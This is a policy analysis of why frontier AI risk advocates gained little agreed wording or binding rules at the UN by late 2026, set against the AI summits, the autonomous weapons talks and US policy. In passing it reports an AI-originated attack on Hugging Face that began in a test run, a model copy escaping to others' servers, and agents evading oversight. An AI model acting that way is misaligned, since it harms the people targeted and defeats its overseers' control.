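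Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, presented the report as an example of independent research shaping AI governance and mentioned that several people from the Mila community had contributed, which is unlikely to reassure a sceptic. A government that dislikes Bengio's policy proposals can use them to cast doubt on the Panel he co-chairs. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, provides some balance because she is better known for her work on disinformation.

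Governments disagreed from the start about how independent the Panel should be. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a loose link that let governments give the Panel administrative guidance, and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford researchers had suggested letting an advisory council review the annual report, as a compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy.

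The rich countries' position protects scientists from ministers who want to delete inconvenient findings. But a developing country with few AI researchers, and little influence over the universities and companies that employ most of them, might reasonably think that other people control a panel free from governments. Line-by-line government approval slows climate scientists down and sometimes weakens their wording, but it also makes the result harder for governments to disown. Because the AI Panel doesn't need that approval, it can write more freely about loss of control, but governments can also ignore its work more easily.

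The AI Panel also works faster than the climate panel. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports, which leaves time for extensive review. The AI Panel published its preliminary report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. The haste is defensible because a slower panel would be describing obsolete models, but it gives critics another reason to treat the findings as provisional.

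Two other critics in the same publication objected more to the Panel's framing than to its membership. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticized the members for treating AI models as independent operators rather than as products that companies make. A sentence such as "AI systems have violated their safety instructions" does leave out the people who trained the system and decided to run it. Most advocates want to put duties on developers, so they could accept this criticism fairly easily by writing "OpenAI's agents" where they now write "AI".

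Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credited the Panel with confronting the concentration of computing power, data and talent, but faulted it for not recommending reforms to redistribute control over them. The General Assembly was responsible for that omission because it had forbidden the Panel to recommend reforms. Still, the criticism suggests that if governments ever relaxed the rule, many people would first want recommendations about who owns computing power.

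## Testing the explanations against each other

Evidence for each of the five explanations is easy to find. Pakistan warned about technological exclusion, the Group of 77 asked for capacity-building, and the United States rejected global governance. But almost any mixture of the five would fit the advocates' poor results, so the useful cases are those where the explanations predict different things.

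### Predictions and two tests

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it would struggle to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of a Western or industry agenda | Developing countries resist safety wording that rich countries propose | Developing countries signing such wording, or leading a campaign for security rules |
| Development and human rights first | Developing countries tolerate the wording but spend no effort on it, even after alarming events | Developing countries giving up something they want for a sentence on loss of control |
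| Consensus and narrow mandates | Strong wording fails on any subject, but does better in votes and small meetings | Strong wording failing in small meetings too |
| American policy | No international body binds American developers, and results worsen after January 2025 | Failure before January 2025, or progress after it |
| Few backers and unsettled science | Wording succeeds once a determined government sponsors it, and support grows with the evidence | Determined sponsors and good evidence, but still no rule |

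Researchers who study single cases often use two tests, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named in the 1990s. A hoop test is a condition an explanation must meet to avoid being ruled out. A smoking-gun test looks for a finding that would be hard to explain in any other way.

Suppose a detective is 50% sure that a suspect robbed a bank. Checking whether phone records show he was in town that day is a hoop test. The chance that they do is 95% if he is guilty and 60% if he is innocent, because he lives nearby. Finding that he was in town raises her confidence only to 61%, but finding that he was elsewhere cuts it to 11%. Searching his car for the stolen cash is a smoking-gun test. The chance of finding it is 20% if he is guilty and 1% if he is innocent. Starting again from 50%, finding the cash raises her confidence to 95%, while not finding it lowers her confidence only to 45%.

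Without negotiating drafts that name the objectors, there is no decisive evidence of why frontier AI risk advocates won little ground. Most of the available tests are hoop tests, which weaken an explanation if it fails but do little to prove it if it passes.

### The AI summits

If the UN's size and procedures were the obstacle, the advocates should have done better in smaller meetings. The AI summits are the obvious comparison because many of the same governments discussed the same technology there.

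The advocates did better on wording at Bletchley Park in 2023, where all 28 countries accepted the kind of warning that UN texts left out. Those countries are very unlikely to have changed their minds about the danger in the four months before the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265. The resolution more likely omitted such a warning because 165 other UN members were involved, its focus was development, and no government pressed for one.

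The number of governments alone could make a large difference. Suppose each government had a 2% chance of objecting to a sentence strongly enough to block it. The chance that nobody objected would be 57% with 28 governments and 2% with 193. Real governments often follow their regional group, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, a sentence that is easy to agree on at a summit could be nearly impossible to pass by consensus at the UN.

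The Bletchley Declaration counts against the distrust explanation. Eleven of the 28 countries that signed it belonged to the Group of 77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. If they had seen talk of catastrophe as a Western excuse to withhold technology, they could have refused to sign. But Britain had chosen the guests, and signing a host's declaration commits a country to little, so their signatures weaken the explanation but do not refute it.

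The later summits focused less on catastrophic risk. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU still agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including models that could evade human oversight. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mainly about access and shared benefits.

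UN procedure cannot explain this change, because the hosts ran the summits themselves. The explanation about development fits somewhat better, since more developing countries took part each time, but it doesn't easily account for France, a rich country that used its summit largely to attract investment. The simplest reading is that each host got roughly the text it wanted, which supports the explanation about backers. Britain wanted a warning about catastrophe and worked for one, while France and India had other aims.

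The G7 is even smaller, and all its members are rich. Its leaders met in France in June 2026, with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer digital space for children. Their texts did not mention even the G7's own voluntary reporting framework for AI developers. Child protection also did better than frontier AI in a group with no development agenda, which suggests that the UN's priorities are only part of the reason.

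None of these meetings produced binding rules on frontier AI, but that is weak evidence because writing law was not their job. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, is a better comparison. In September 2024 it opened a binding AI treaty for signature, and the Biden administration signed. But the treaty is mostly about human rights and democracy, exempts national security, and lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies. Governments could agree on a binding AI treaty in a smaller organisation as long as it placed few demands on frontier developers.

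Legislatures went further than the UN did. The EU's AI law has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the reporting provisions in California's SB 53 cover four categories of risk, according to Tanner and colleagues. Both the EU and California can fine companies.

Other intergovernmental bodies did not impose an obligation either, so the UN was not the main obstacle to one. This considerably strengthens the explanation about American policy. The UN's size probably did affect the wording, which moderately strengthens the procedural explanation. Early drafts of resolution 78/265 showing each delegation's edits would help settle the point. Officials whose governments signed the Bletchley Declaration could also be interviewed about whether anyone asked their missions in New York to carry its wording over.

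### Autonomous weapons

The broad version of the distrust explanation is that developing countries resist international security rules because powerful states use such rules to hold others back. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a good test of this because they use AI, rules on them are discussed at the UN, and those rules would restrict a technology in which rich countries lead.

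Many developing countries have campaigned for those rules. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. That autumn the General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. Egypt's delegate said afterwards that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, as the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records.

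The vote was 164 to 5, with eight abstentions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists the opponents as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Support has stayed near that level. The Assembly adopted a second resolution in 2024 with 166 votes in favour, according to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6. In 2026, support stood at 163 states, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

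Voting for a resolution commits a government to little, so support for a treaty is more revealing. States had been discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from a draft the Dutch chair had been revising since 2024. A year later, more than 70 states supported negotiating from it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also called the text a good enough starting point.

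The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries that led the push for a binding protocol, along with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, 65 fewer than voted for the Assembly resolution.

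A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but did not get a mandate to do so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the last days of the talks. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three neither was in the text.

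The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to JURIST. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that Israel also opposed binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

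The broad version of the distrust explanation fails this hoop test. Some developing countries lead the campaign for a security rule, so developing countries do not resist such rules in general. Even Pakistan, which warned the Security Council about technological exclusion, told the weapons conference that its decision would determine whether the convention remained credible.

A narrower version of this explanation still holds. Governments could sensibly support rules on autonomous weapons and be suspicious of rules on frontier AI. Weapons rules would restrain the armies that poorer countries fear, and would not stop a hospital in Lahore from buying software. Frontier AI rules might leave those armies unrestrained and keep the hospital from buying software, if they led to restrictions on chips or open models. India's record suggests that interests matter more than a country's level of development.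 India has a large army and its own defence industry. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it voted against the 2023 weapons resolution, and Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) lists it with the United States, Russia and Israel as an opponent of binding weapons rules.

The weapons campaign also had almost everything the frontier AI advocates lacked, including committed sponsors, a draft text and visible victims. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes drone attacks in Sudan that reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, in one weekend in November 2026. Not every drone is autonomous, but delegates could understand the danger without a forecast. The campaign still won no binding rule, so more backers and better evidence would probably not have been enough to win one for frontier AI.

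Consensus and the opposition of major military powers are the obvious reasons. The evidence for them is close to conclusive in the weapons talks, where observers recorded which words disappeared and which governments objected to them. But the need for consensus explains less of what happened to frontier AI in the Assembly. Under the weapons convention, any one of the 128 parties can in practice block a decision. In the Assembly, supporters of weapons rules called or accepted votes and won by large margins four years in a row, and the governments worried about frontier AI could have done the same.

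Another First Committee text supports this. In 2025 the committee adopted a resolution, proposed by Mexico and other countries, to keep nuclear weapon systems under human control. The resolution expressed concern that faults in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). It is about military systems, so it doesn't give the advocates agreed language on frontier AI. But it shows that a UN committee can accept a sentence about an AI-caused disaster once a government writes and proposes one. This is the best evidence that the advocates' main problem with wording was the lack of a sponsor.

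Researchers could test the narrower version of the distrust explanation by reading all of the roughly 1,500 submissions to the first Global Dialogue and recording how each government described safety rules. If few governments mentioned withheld technology, even this version would explain little. Records of the Group of 77's private coordination meetings would be better evidence, but the Group is unlikely to publish them.

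### Before and after the summer of 2026

If delegations had mainly been waiting for evidence, the events of summer 2026 should have changed their behaviour. When leaders met in September, they could cite both the Scientific Panel's findings and the attack on Hugging Face.

Attention to AI certainly rose, but the Assembly president's count of delegations that raised it compared 2026 with 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Most of the increase could have happened by 2025, and without a comparable count for that year, nobody can tell how much of it the summer's events caused. AI also did not displace other subjects. In Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the president says that the word "peace" came before all others in the speeches.

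Individual leaders make a better comparison. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, presided over the 2025 Security Council meeting where Bengio warned about loss of control. In his Assembly speech a year later, Lee warned that AI's benefits could be unevenly shared and promised a global AI hub to help with problems such as climate change and food security, Xinhua reported. He may have been equally worried about loss of control, but he chose to talk about other issues. Pakistan moved the other way, towards limits on AI's future capabilities.

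The agreed wording barely changed. As far as news accounts show, even the text the Second Committee approved in November did not mention loss of control.

This result weakens the idea that missing evidence was the main obstacle to wording on loss of control. If the simple form of that idea were right, governments would have proposed a sentence on it once they had a UN scientific report and a real incident to cite, but none appears to have done so by early December. The explanation based on development priorities does better, because it correctly predicts that leaders would still ask mostly for access even while talking about AI far more.

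The test is not very strong, however, because diplomacy is slow. The autonomous weapons coalition took a year to grow from 42 countries to more than 70, even with a draft to discuss. No one can fairly judge the evidence from 2026 until at least the end of 2027.

A count of how many speakers mentioned catastrophic risk or loss of control in 2025 and 2026, using the same rules for both years, would make the test stronger. The UN publishes the speeches, so a student could do this in a few weeks. The "common understandings" due at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 would also help. If they omit loss of control after a year of evidence and publicity, it will be hard to argue that governments only needed more information.

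### American policy in 2024 and afterwards

The fourth comparison is between the last year of the Biden administration and the first two years of Trump's second term. If the change of government caused the shortfall, the advocates should have gained agreed wording in 2024 and stopped gaining it in 2025.

The claim that Trump's return caused frontier AI risk advocates to win little ground fails its hoop test, because a cause has to come before its effect and the advocates weren't gaining ground under Biden either. The one improvement in agreed text since the end of 2024, the terms of the Scientific Panel, came seven months after Trump's return.

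The change still affected US positions. In Seoul in 2024, the United States joined a statement on severe risks from frontier models, but in Paris nine months later it refused to sign a much milder text. At the UN, it neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, but by November 2026 it was one of the main opponents of binding weapons rules.

It is more accurate to say that the change made an existing shortfall harder to repair. The advocates lost their most powerful potential sponsor just before the evidence improved. Governments that wanted stronger wording now had to plan for a vote or leave out whatever might provoke one. At an expert discussion in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants doubted that the coming Assembly session would produce anything substantive unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. The two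 countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September, but no UN text had followed by early December. Their narrow deal was evidently not enough, though it was only ten weeks old by then.

Both administrations refused to accept obligations that would put American developers under international authority, and no effective rule emerged under either. This cannot prove that the American refusal was the cause, because China was also unwilling throughout to offer limits on its own developers. Either country could probably have prevented an effective rule, so it may be wrong to blame only one of them.

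The American delegation's instructions for resolution 78/265 would show whether Biden's diplomats ever asked for a sentence on catastrophe. If they did and other delegations refused, that would considerably strengthen the explanations based on distrust and development priorities. If they never asked, that would strengthen the explanation about backers. The instructions may stay secret for decades, but the diplomats who followed them can give interviews now. The next test of the lock-in claim is whether the United States tries to stop the May 2027 session from agreeing on anything about safety, or stays away and lets others decide.

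### How the explanations rank

The table rates how well each explanation accounts for the advocates' limited success in getting attention before 2026, the absence of wording on catastrophic risk, and the absence of obligations on developers. The ratings are judgements based on these comparisons, and those in the middle column are the least certain.

| Explanation | Limited attention before 2026 | Missing wording | Missing obligations |
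|---|---|---|---|
| Few backers and unsettled science | Strong | Strong for backers, weak for science | Weak |
| Development and human rights first | Moderate | Moderate to strong | Weak |
| Consensus and narrow mandates | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| American policy | Weak | Weak in 2024, moderate since | Strong |
| Distrust of a Western or industry agenda | Weak | Weak to moderate | Weak |

Attention is the easiest to explain. The subject reached the Security Council whenever a government holding the presidency wanted it there, and interest grew as AI systems became more capable and then caused a serious incident. Neither distrust nor American opposition kept it off the agenda in 2026.

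The lack of a committed sponsor best explains the wording of the UN texts. The Bletchley declaration and the resolution on nuclear weapon systems both included warnings that governments wanted and wrote. Development priorities are the next most important explanation, because they explain why so few governments volunteered to sponsor a warning and why the events of summer 2026 changed speeches more than texts. The need for consensus matters mostly because drafters anticipate objections.

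The order is nearly reversed for obligations. American refusal ranks first, probably together with China's, and procedure is next because the Assembly cannot bind companies even by a vote. Distrust hardly matters, because OpenAI would still have had no duty under a UN rule if every member of the Group of 77 had trusted the advocates completely.

Several of these obstacles also make each other worse. American withdrawal removed a possible sponsor and a possible source of money for capacity-building, which might have won over governments with other priorities. Consensus gives a distrustful minority more influence than it would have in a vote. And when few governments back a proposal, its opponents don't need to object openly, which is why there is so little evidence on distrust. Distrust could be a much larger obstacle than it looks, but nobody has encountered it yet.

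Distrust also ranks low partly because of this gap in the record. It would move close to the top of the explanations for the wording if even one draft showed that members of the Group of 77 had struck out a sentence on loss of control, and had refused it even when it came with an offer of computing power. If a government proposes such a sentence for May 2027 and most of the Group accepts it, that would suggest that proposing one in 2024 might have worked.

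## What the advocates concluded and changed

If UN texts leave out loss of control mainly because no government sponsored the wording, the advocates need to find one that will propose it. Placing a duty on OpenAI is a separate problem if American refusal best explains the lack of obligations, because the advocates would then need US agreement or some way around it.

Few advocates have explained in public which problem they are now trying to solve. Neither the Simon Institute nor The Future Society appears to have published a review of its work at the UN. This isn't very surprising, because an organisation that relies on diplomats' cooperation gains little by saying publicly which of them let it down, and the red lines campaign's own deadline, the end of 2026, has not quite passed.

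### Lessons the advocates stated

The closest thing to a review is *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from CeSIA that appeared after the Global Call for AI Red Lines began, though it is mostly about future work. It calls for research on whether campaigners should seek a Security Council resolution, a General Assembly resolution, a G7 agreement or a coalition of willing countries, which might be fastest. So the campaign had asked governments for an agreement within about 15 months without having settled where they should negotiate it. The agenda also lists "finding our champions" as a task, notes that Britain started the AI summits and asks, "Who could be the champion now?"

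The same agenda overstates the level of support. It cites an analysis of a Security Council debate in which nearly all members favoured regulating AI or establishing red lines. By that measure, a government that wants to regulate deepfakes would count as a supporter.

At an AI Safety Connect session in New Delhi in February 2026, Jaan Tallinn gave two reasons why governments had not acted, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He said that Washington has mixed motives because it counts on AI to stay ahead of its rivals, and that people elsewhere do not realise how large the danger is. He argued that, with enough public pressure, other countries could make governance possible, since together they have more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries. He is right about the totals, because the United States and China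 have about a fifth of the world's people and a little over two fifths of its output, but the rest is split among 191 other UN members. His second reason is also somewhat weakened by what happened in autumn 2026, when leaders heard far more about the danger and many still asked mainly for access.

LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who worry about AI catastrophe, contains little debate about the UN. One user, who had spent "a couple of hours" trying to understand the UN's role, recommended the Simon Institute's seven-page response to the first draft of the Global Digital Compact in a 2024 post, *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. In the forum's discussion of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, one commenter was disappointed that the call did not mention extinction. Another agreed, but wondered whether extinction was too vague for such a document. They were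 discussing an open letter, though, and diplomats would have raised different objections.

### Lessons their conduct suggests

The advocates' actions are harder to interpret, because organisations can change tactics for reasons unrelated to the UN. For example, in 2025 Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that international diplomacy "has shown in the past that it can do wonders", as Communications of the ACM reported. A year later he was asking each country to use its own law.

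The Future of Life Institute kept working with the UN. In June 2026 its multilateral governance team published the *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which sorted recent advances in AI under the Dialogue's four themes, including human rights and the divides between countries. The institute had apparently learned to present the subject in terms that delegations already used. It also had a project with an Indian partner, MAPAI-India. At a side event in Geneva, the former Irish president Mary Robinson cited it as a model and said that governments must not abandon multilateralism, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026).

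Other people appealed directly to the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that the French campaign group Pause IA planned a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty. Both appeals fit the view that nothing binding can happen without those two governments, but the employees mostly worked for American companies and might have addressed the US government anyway.

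The advocates' statements and conduct together suggest four strategies, and many of the same people are pursuing several at once.

### Staying at the UN and adding capacity-building

Those who argue for staying in the UN processes assume that distrust and development priorities held the advocates back, and that a better offer could overcome both. The NYU Center on International Cooperation made this case in January 2026, in a paper that Norway helped to fund. The center conceded that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argued that only the UN can bring every government together with companies and the public, and so make rules that most countries regard as fair.

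The paper proposed a single "roadmap" with six annexes. It combined a framework for testing frontier models with shared computing power, datasets in more languages and a voluntary trust fund. A minister who did not care about the risk of losing control of AI could then support the whole roadmap to get the computing power. Nobody had publicly offered this kind of trade in the earlier negotiations.

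Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn’t Need Another UN AI Declaration* proposed a narrower step, a standing UN workstream on catastrophic and frontier risks. Its members would come from every region, and it could commission independent technical assessments. Developing countries would help decide which risks counted, rather than simply inherit a list from frontier companies or Northern institutions. The workstream would address part of the complaint about exclusion and give the advocates a permanent place to make their case.

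Neither idea appears to have gone beyond a written proposal. The strategy's main product so far is the Scientific Panel, whose brief on misaligned agents gives delegations something to cite. Outside the UN, Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi session that he wanted the discussion to outlast any one government and the standards to be more than "strong on paper". The immediate risks he described were online fraud, scams and deepfakes.

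So advocates who build partnerships in developing countries may end up helping to build institutions for other kinds of safety. Those institutions could still be useful, since an office that tests chatbots for fraud could learn to test them for dangerous biological knowledge. Delay is a more serious risk, because the New Delhi panellists thought the next 12 to 24 months were critical, and the second Global Dialogue will take place 15 months after they spoke.

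### Smaller coalitions of willing states

A smaller forum makes sense if the UN's size and habit of consensus were the main obstacles. France tried one on 9 November 2026, when President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The version Government.nl published the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

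The declaration's wording is much closer to what the advocates wanted than that of any General Assembly resolution on AI. The signatories committed to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to "loss of control", a phrase that even the Finnish and Norwegian call had avoided. The declaration also cites that call and the Security Council's September meeting as groundwork, so the attention the advocates won in New York helped to produce it, although it is not a UN text.

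Companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers committed to disclose their models' known risks and to have mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test run, which a rule about released products might not have covered. But it applies only to operations "within their control", and a company can't switch off a copy of a model that has escaped to someone else's servers.

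Other commitments are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. But governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which each could set up on its own.

The advocates disagreed about the declaration. AI Safety Connect and Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, both endorsed it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA complained it was too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA's research agenda illustrates such a limit with aviation, where regulators require that a catastrophic system failure happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year should expect one such failure in ten years. The Paris signatories agreed on no comparable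 figure for AI, and nobody yet knows how to calculate one reliably.

The missing signatures are an equally large weakness. Stanciuc reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but that the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Because joining is voluntary, the coalition lacks the governments of the two countries that build most frontier models.

Britain hopes to bring them in through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

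The G20 is a reasonable choice, since its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and the African Union. But it usually works by consensus, so the American objections would matter there too. For now the Compact is only a proposal. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, so Britain could end up with neither if the talks went badly.

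### National law

In its statements of September 2026, the Future of Life Institute assumed that international bodies cannot bind companies soon enough. On 24 September, Aguirre welcomed calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but said that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to adopt licensing, criminal liability for executives and market exclusion, to make the companies themselves liable for harm, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement.

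The licensing demand would require companies to guarantee that a system was controllable and safe before developing it, and again before releasing it. The Scientific Panel had found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. If regulators took the word "guarantee" literally, they could not license any frontier agent today, and the scheme would work as a moratorium. Some advocates would welcome that, but a government might agree to licensing without realising how much it was being asked to stop.

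Four days later the institute's policy director, Brakel, welcomed the idea of an international institution but warned governments not to build a "liability shield" for the companies. For example, a company might accept inspectors in return for protection from lawsuits, leaving people harmed by its systems without their main remedy. He also wanted countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. So the institute wanted national rules now while preparing the technology for a later international agreement.

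National law has the best record of the four strategies, because the EU and California already impose duties enforceable with fines. But they adopted those rules before September 2026, and no country appears to have accepted the institute's whole list since then.

The strategy also works much better for large markets than for small ones. Suppose complying with a licensing law would cost a company 1% of its revenue. It would comply if the market brought in 20% of its revenue, as Europe might, but it would probably leave a country that brought in 0.1%. That country would lose the service and gain little safety, since an AI system that escaped in California could still reach its computers. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) gave a related warning that, without a binding common framework based on the continent's AI strategy,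 African states would go on negotiating one at a time with more powerful regulatory blocs.

### Asking for less at first

Some advocates responded to the same difficulties by asking for less at first. This approach assumes that ambitious proposals do badly when states draft texts by consensus, and that the US government objects more to a central authority than to safety rules. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is the clearest example. Xinhua reports that he combined it with two harder requests: systems that would let states verify each other's commitments, and common testing standards with a way to notify others of serious incidents.

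Almost every country has already renounced biological weapons under a 1972 convention, which bans developing them by any method. A ban on using AI to develop them would therefore require governments to give up very little, and might add very little to the convention. The ban would be more useful if it required AI developers to test whether their models help people make such weapons, because the convention has no inspectors and places no duties directly on companies.

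Another modest approach is to build on what governments already do at home. On 6 July 2026, the first day of the Global Dialogue, the think tank Strategic Foresight Group launched a study at a Geneva event that the ICT4Peace Foundation co-hosted. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* summarises it. The study compared the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and found that they were increasingly adopting complementary approaches to extreme risks: offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation of information, and loss of control. Their common safeguards included testing before deployment, protecting model weights (the files needed to copy a model) and reporting incidents.

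The study proposed a compact rather than a central regulator, with minimum safeguards against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and against an irreversible loss of human control. It also argued for "demand-side governance", in which countries without frontier models can still influence those models through their markets, public purchasing, investment and energy supplies.

This idea is attractive for the UN because governments would be writing down something they can say they already do. But rules under the same heading can differ greatly. Testing before release is voluntary in the United States, while the EU's law imposes duties, and Chinese rules on AI safety also protect the state from criticism. A compact could record that all three test models and still leave each free to decide what counts as a test.

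Companies' own policies could also be a starting point. CeSIA's agenda suggests merging the thresholds at which developers say they would stop, so that campaigners could tell governments that "all major labs already support this minimum red line". It cites an OpenAI policy under which the company would halt development until it had adequate safeguards if AI sped up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. The author admits that company thresholds are often weak or vague, so companies can easily reinterpret them when the next model arrives.

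The agenda also gives campaigners a good reason for restraint. If they call for limits too early, people may not believe them the next time. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019, and the author thinks that banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

So far, the result closest to what this strategy seeks is the American and Chinese channel for AI incidents, which the two governments arranged themselves. If advocates ask for less, governments may grant the small request and consider the subject closed. A ban on AI-designed pathogens, for example, would do nothing about a system that its developers could not shut down. But even a weak sentence becomes agreed language once governments adopt it, and the advocates have lacked agreed language from the start.

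### Whether coalitions repeat the exclusion

Developing countries already complained that others wrote the rules, and a declaration from Paris could easily strengthen that complaint. Only two of the nine governments on the longer list, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, belong to the Group of 77. The South Centre had told the Global Dialogue in July that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". The NYU paper objected similarly to "club arrangements", whose rules would reflect the balance of power among a few AI countries and companies. Norway had helped pay for the paper, and it signed the declaration in Paris ten months later.

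The number of venues is itself a problem. Research ICT Africa points out that overlapping initiatives let governments and companies "forum shop" by taking an issue wherever they expect the best result. France can host a meeting in Paris and Britain can use the G20, but a country with one digital diplomat cannot attend every forum.

The Paris declaration is open to anyone, and Sierra Leone joined almost at once. That only partly defends coalitions, because a country that signs a finished text is accepting other people's standards, which the Congolese foreign minister had objected to in September. Tanner and colleagues report that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout its G7 discussions earlier in the year, so France can also say that it consulted more widely than the signatures suggest. None of the five is on either published list of Paris signatories.

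Another reply is that small meetings can produce ideas that larger ones use later. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke credits the Bletchley Declaration with creating a shared international vocabulary for frontier AI risk. This praise is notable because Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. But three years later, the General Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI had not adopted that vocabulary.

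A coalition could also form inside the UN. On a podcast summarised in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Governing the Machine*, Nur Laiq said that "you don't need all 193 States to agree on everything", because the UN can work through formal blocs and informal groups of friends. China and Zambia formed a group of friends on capacity-building. A similar group on frontier AI, with Kenya or Singapore as a co-chair, could draft a sentence for the 2027 Dialogue and let other delegations edit it before it was finished. If companies took part, the group would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, as Laiq also said.

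The objection is strongest where exclusion would endanger a country. If an AI agent began breaking into hospital networks, the Paris signatories might warn each other through the alert systems they have promised to develop. The declaration does not commit them to warn anyone else, so a hospital in Lusaka might learn of the attacks only after it had been hit. Sharing such warnings with every UN member would take the coalition little effort and would not require it to negotiate its standards with 193 governments.
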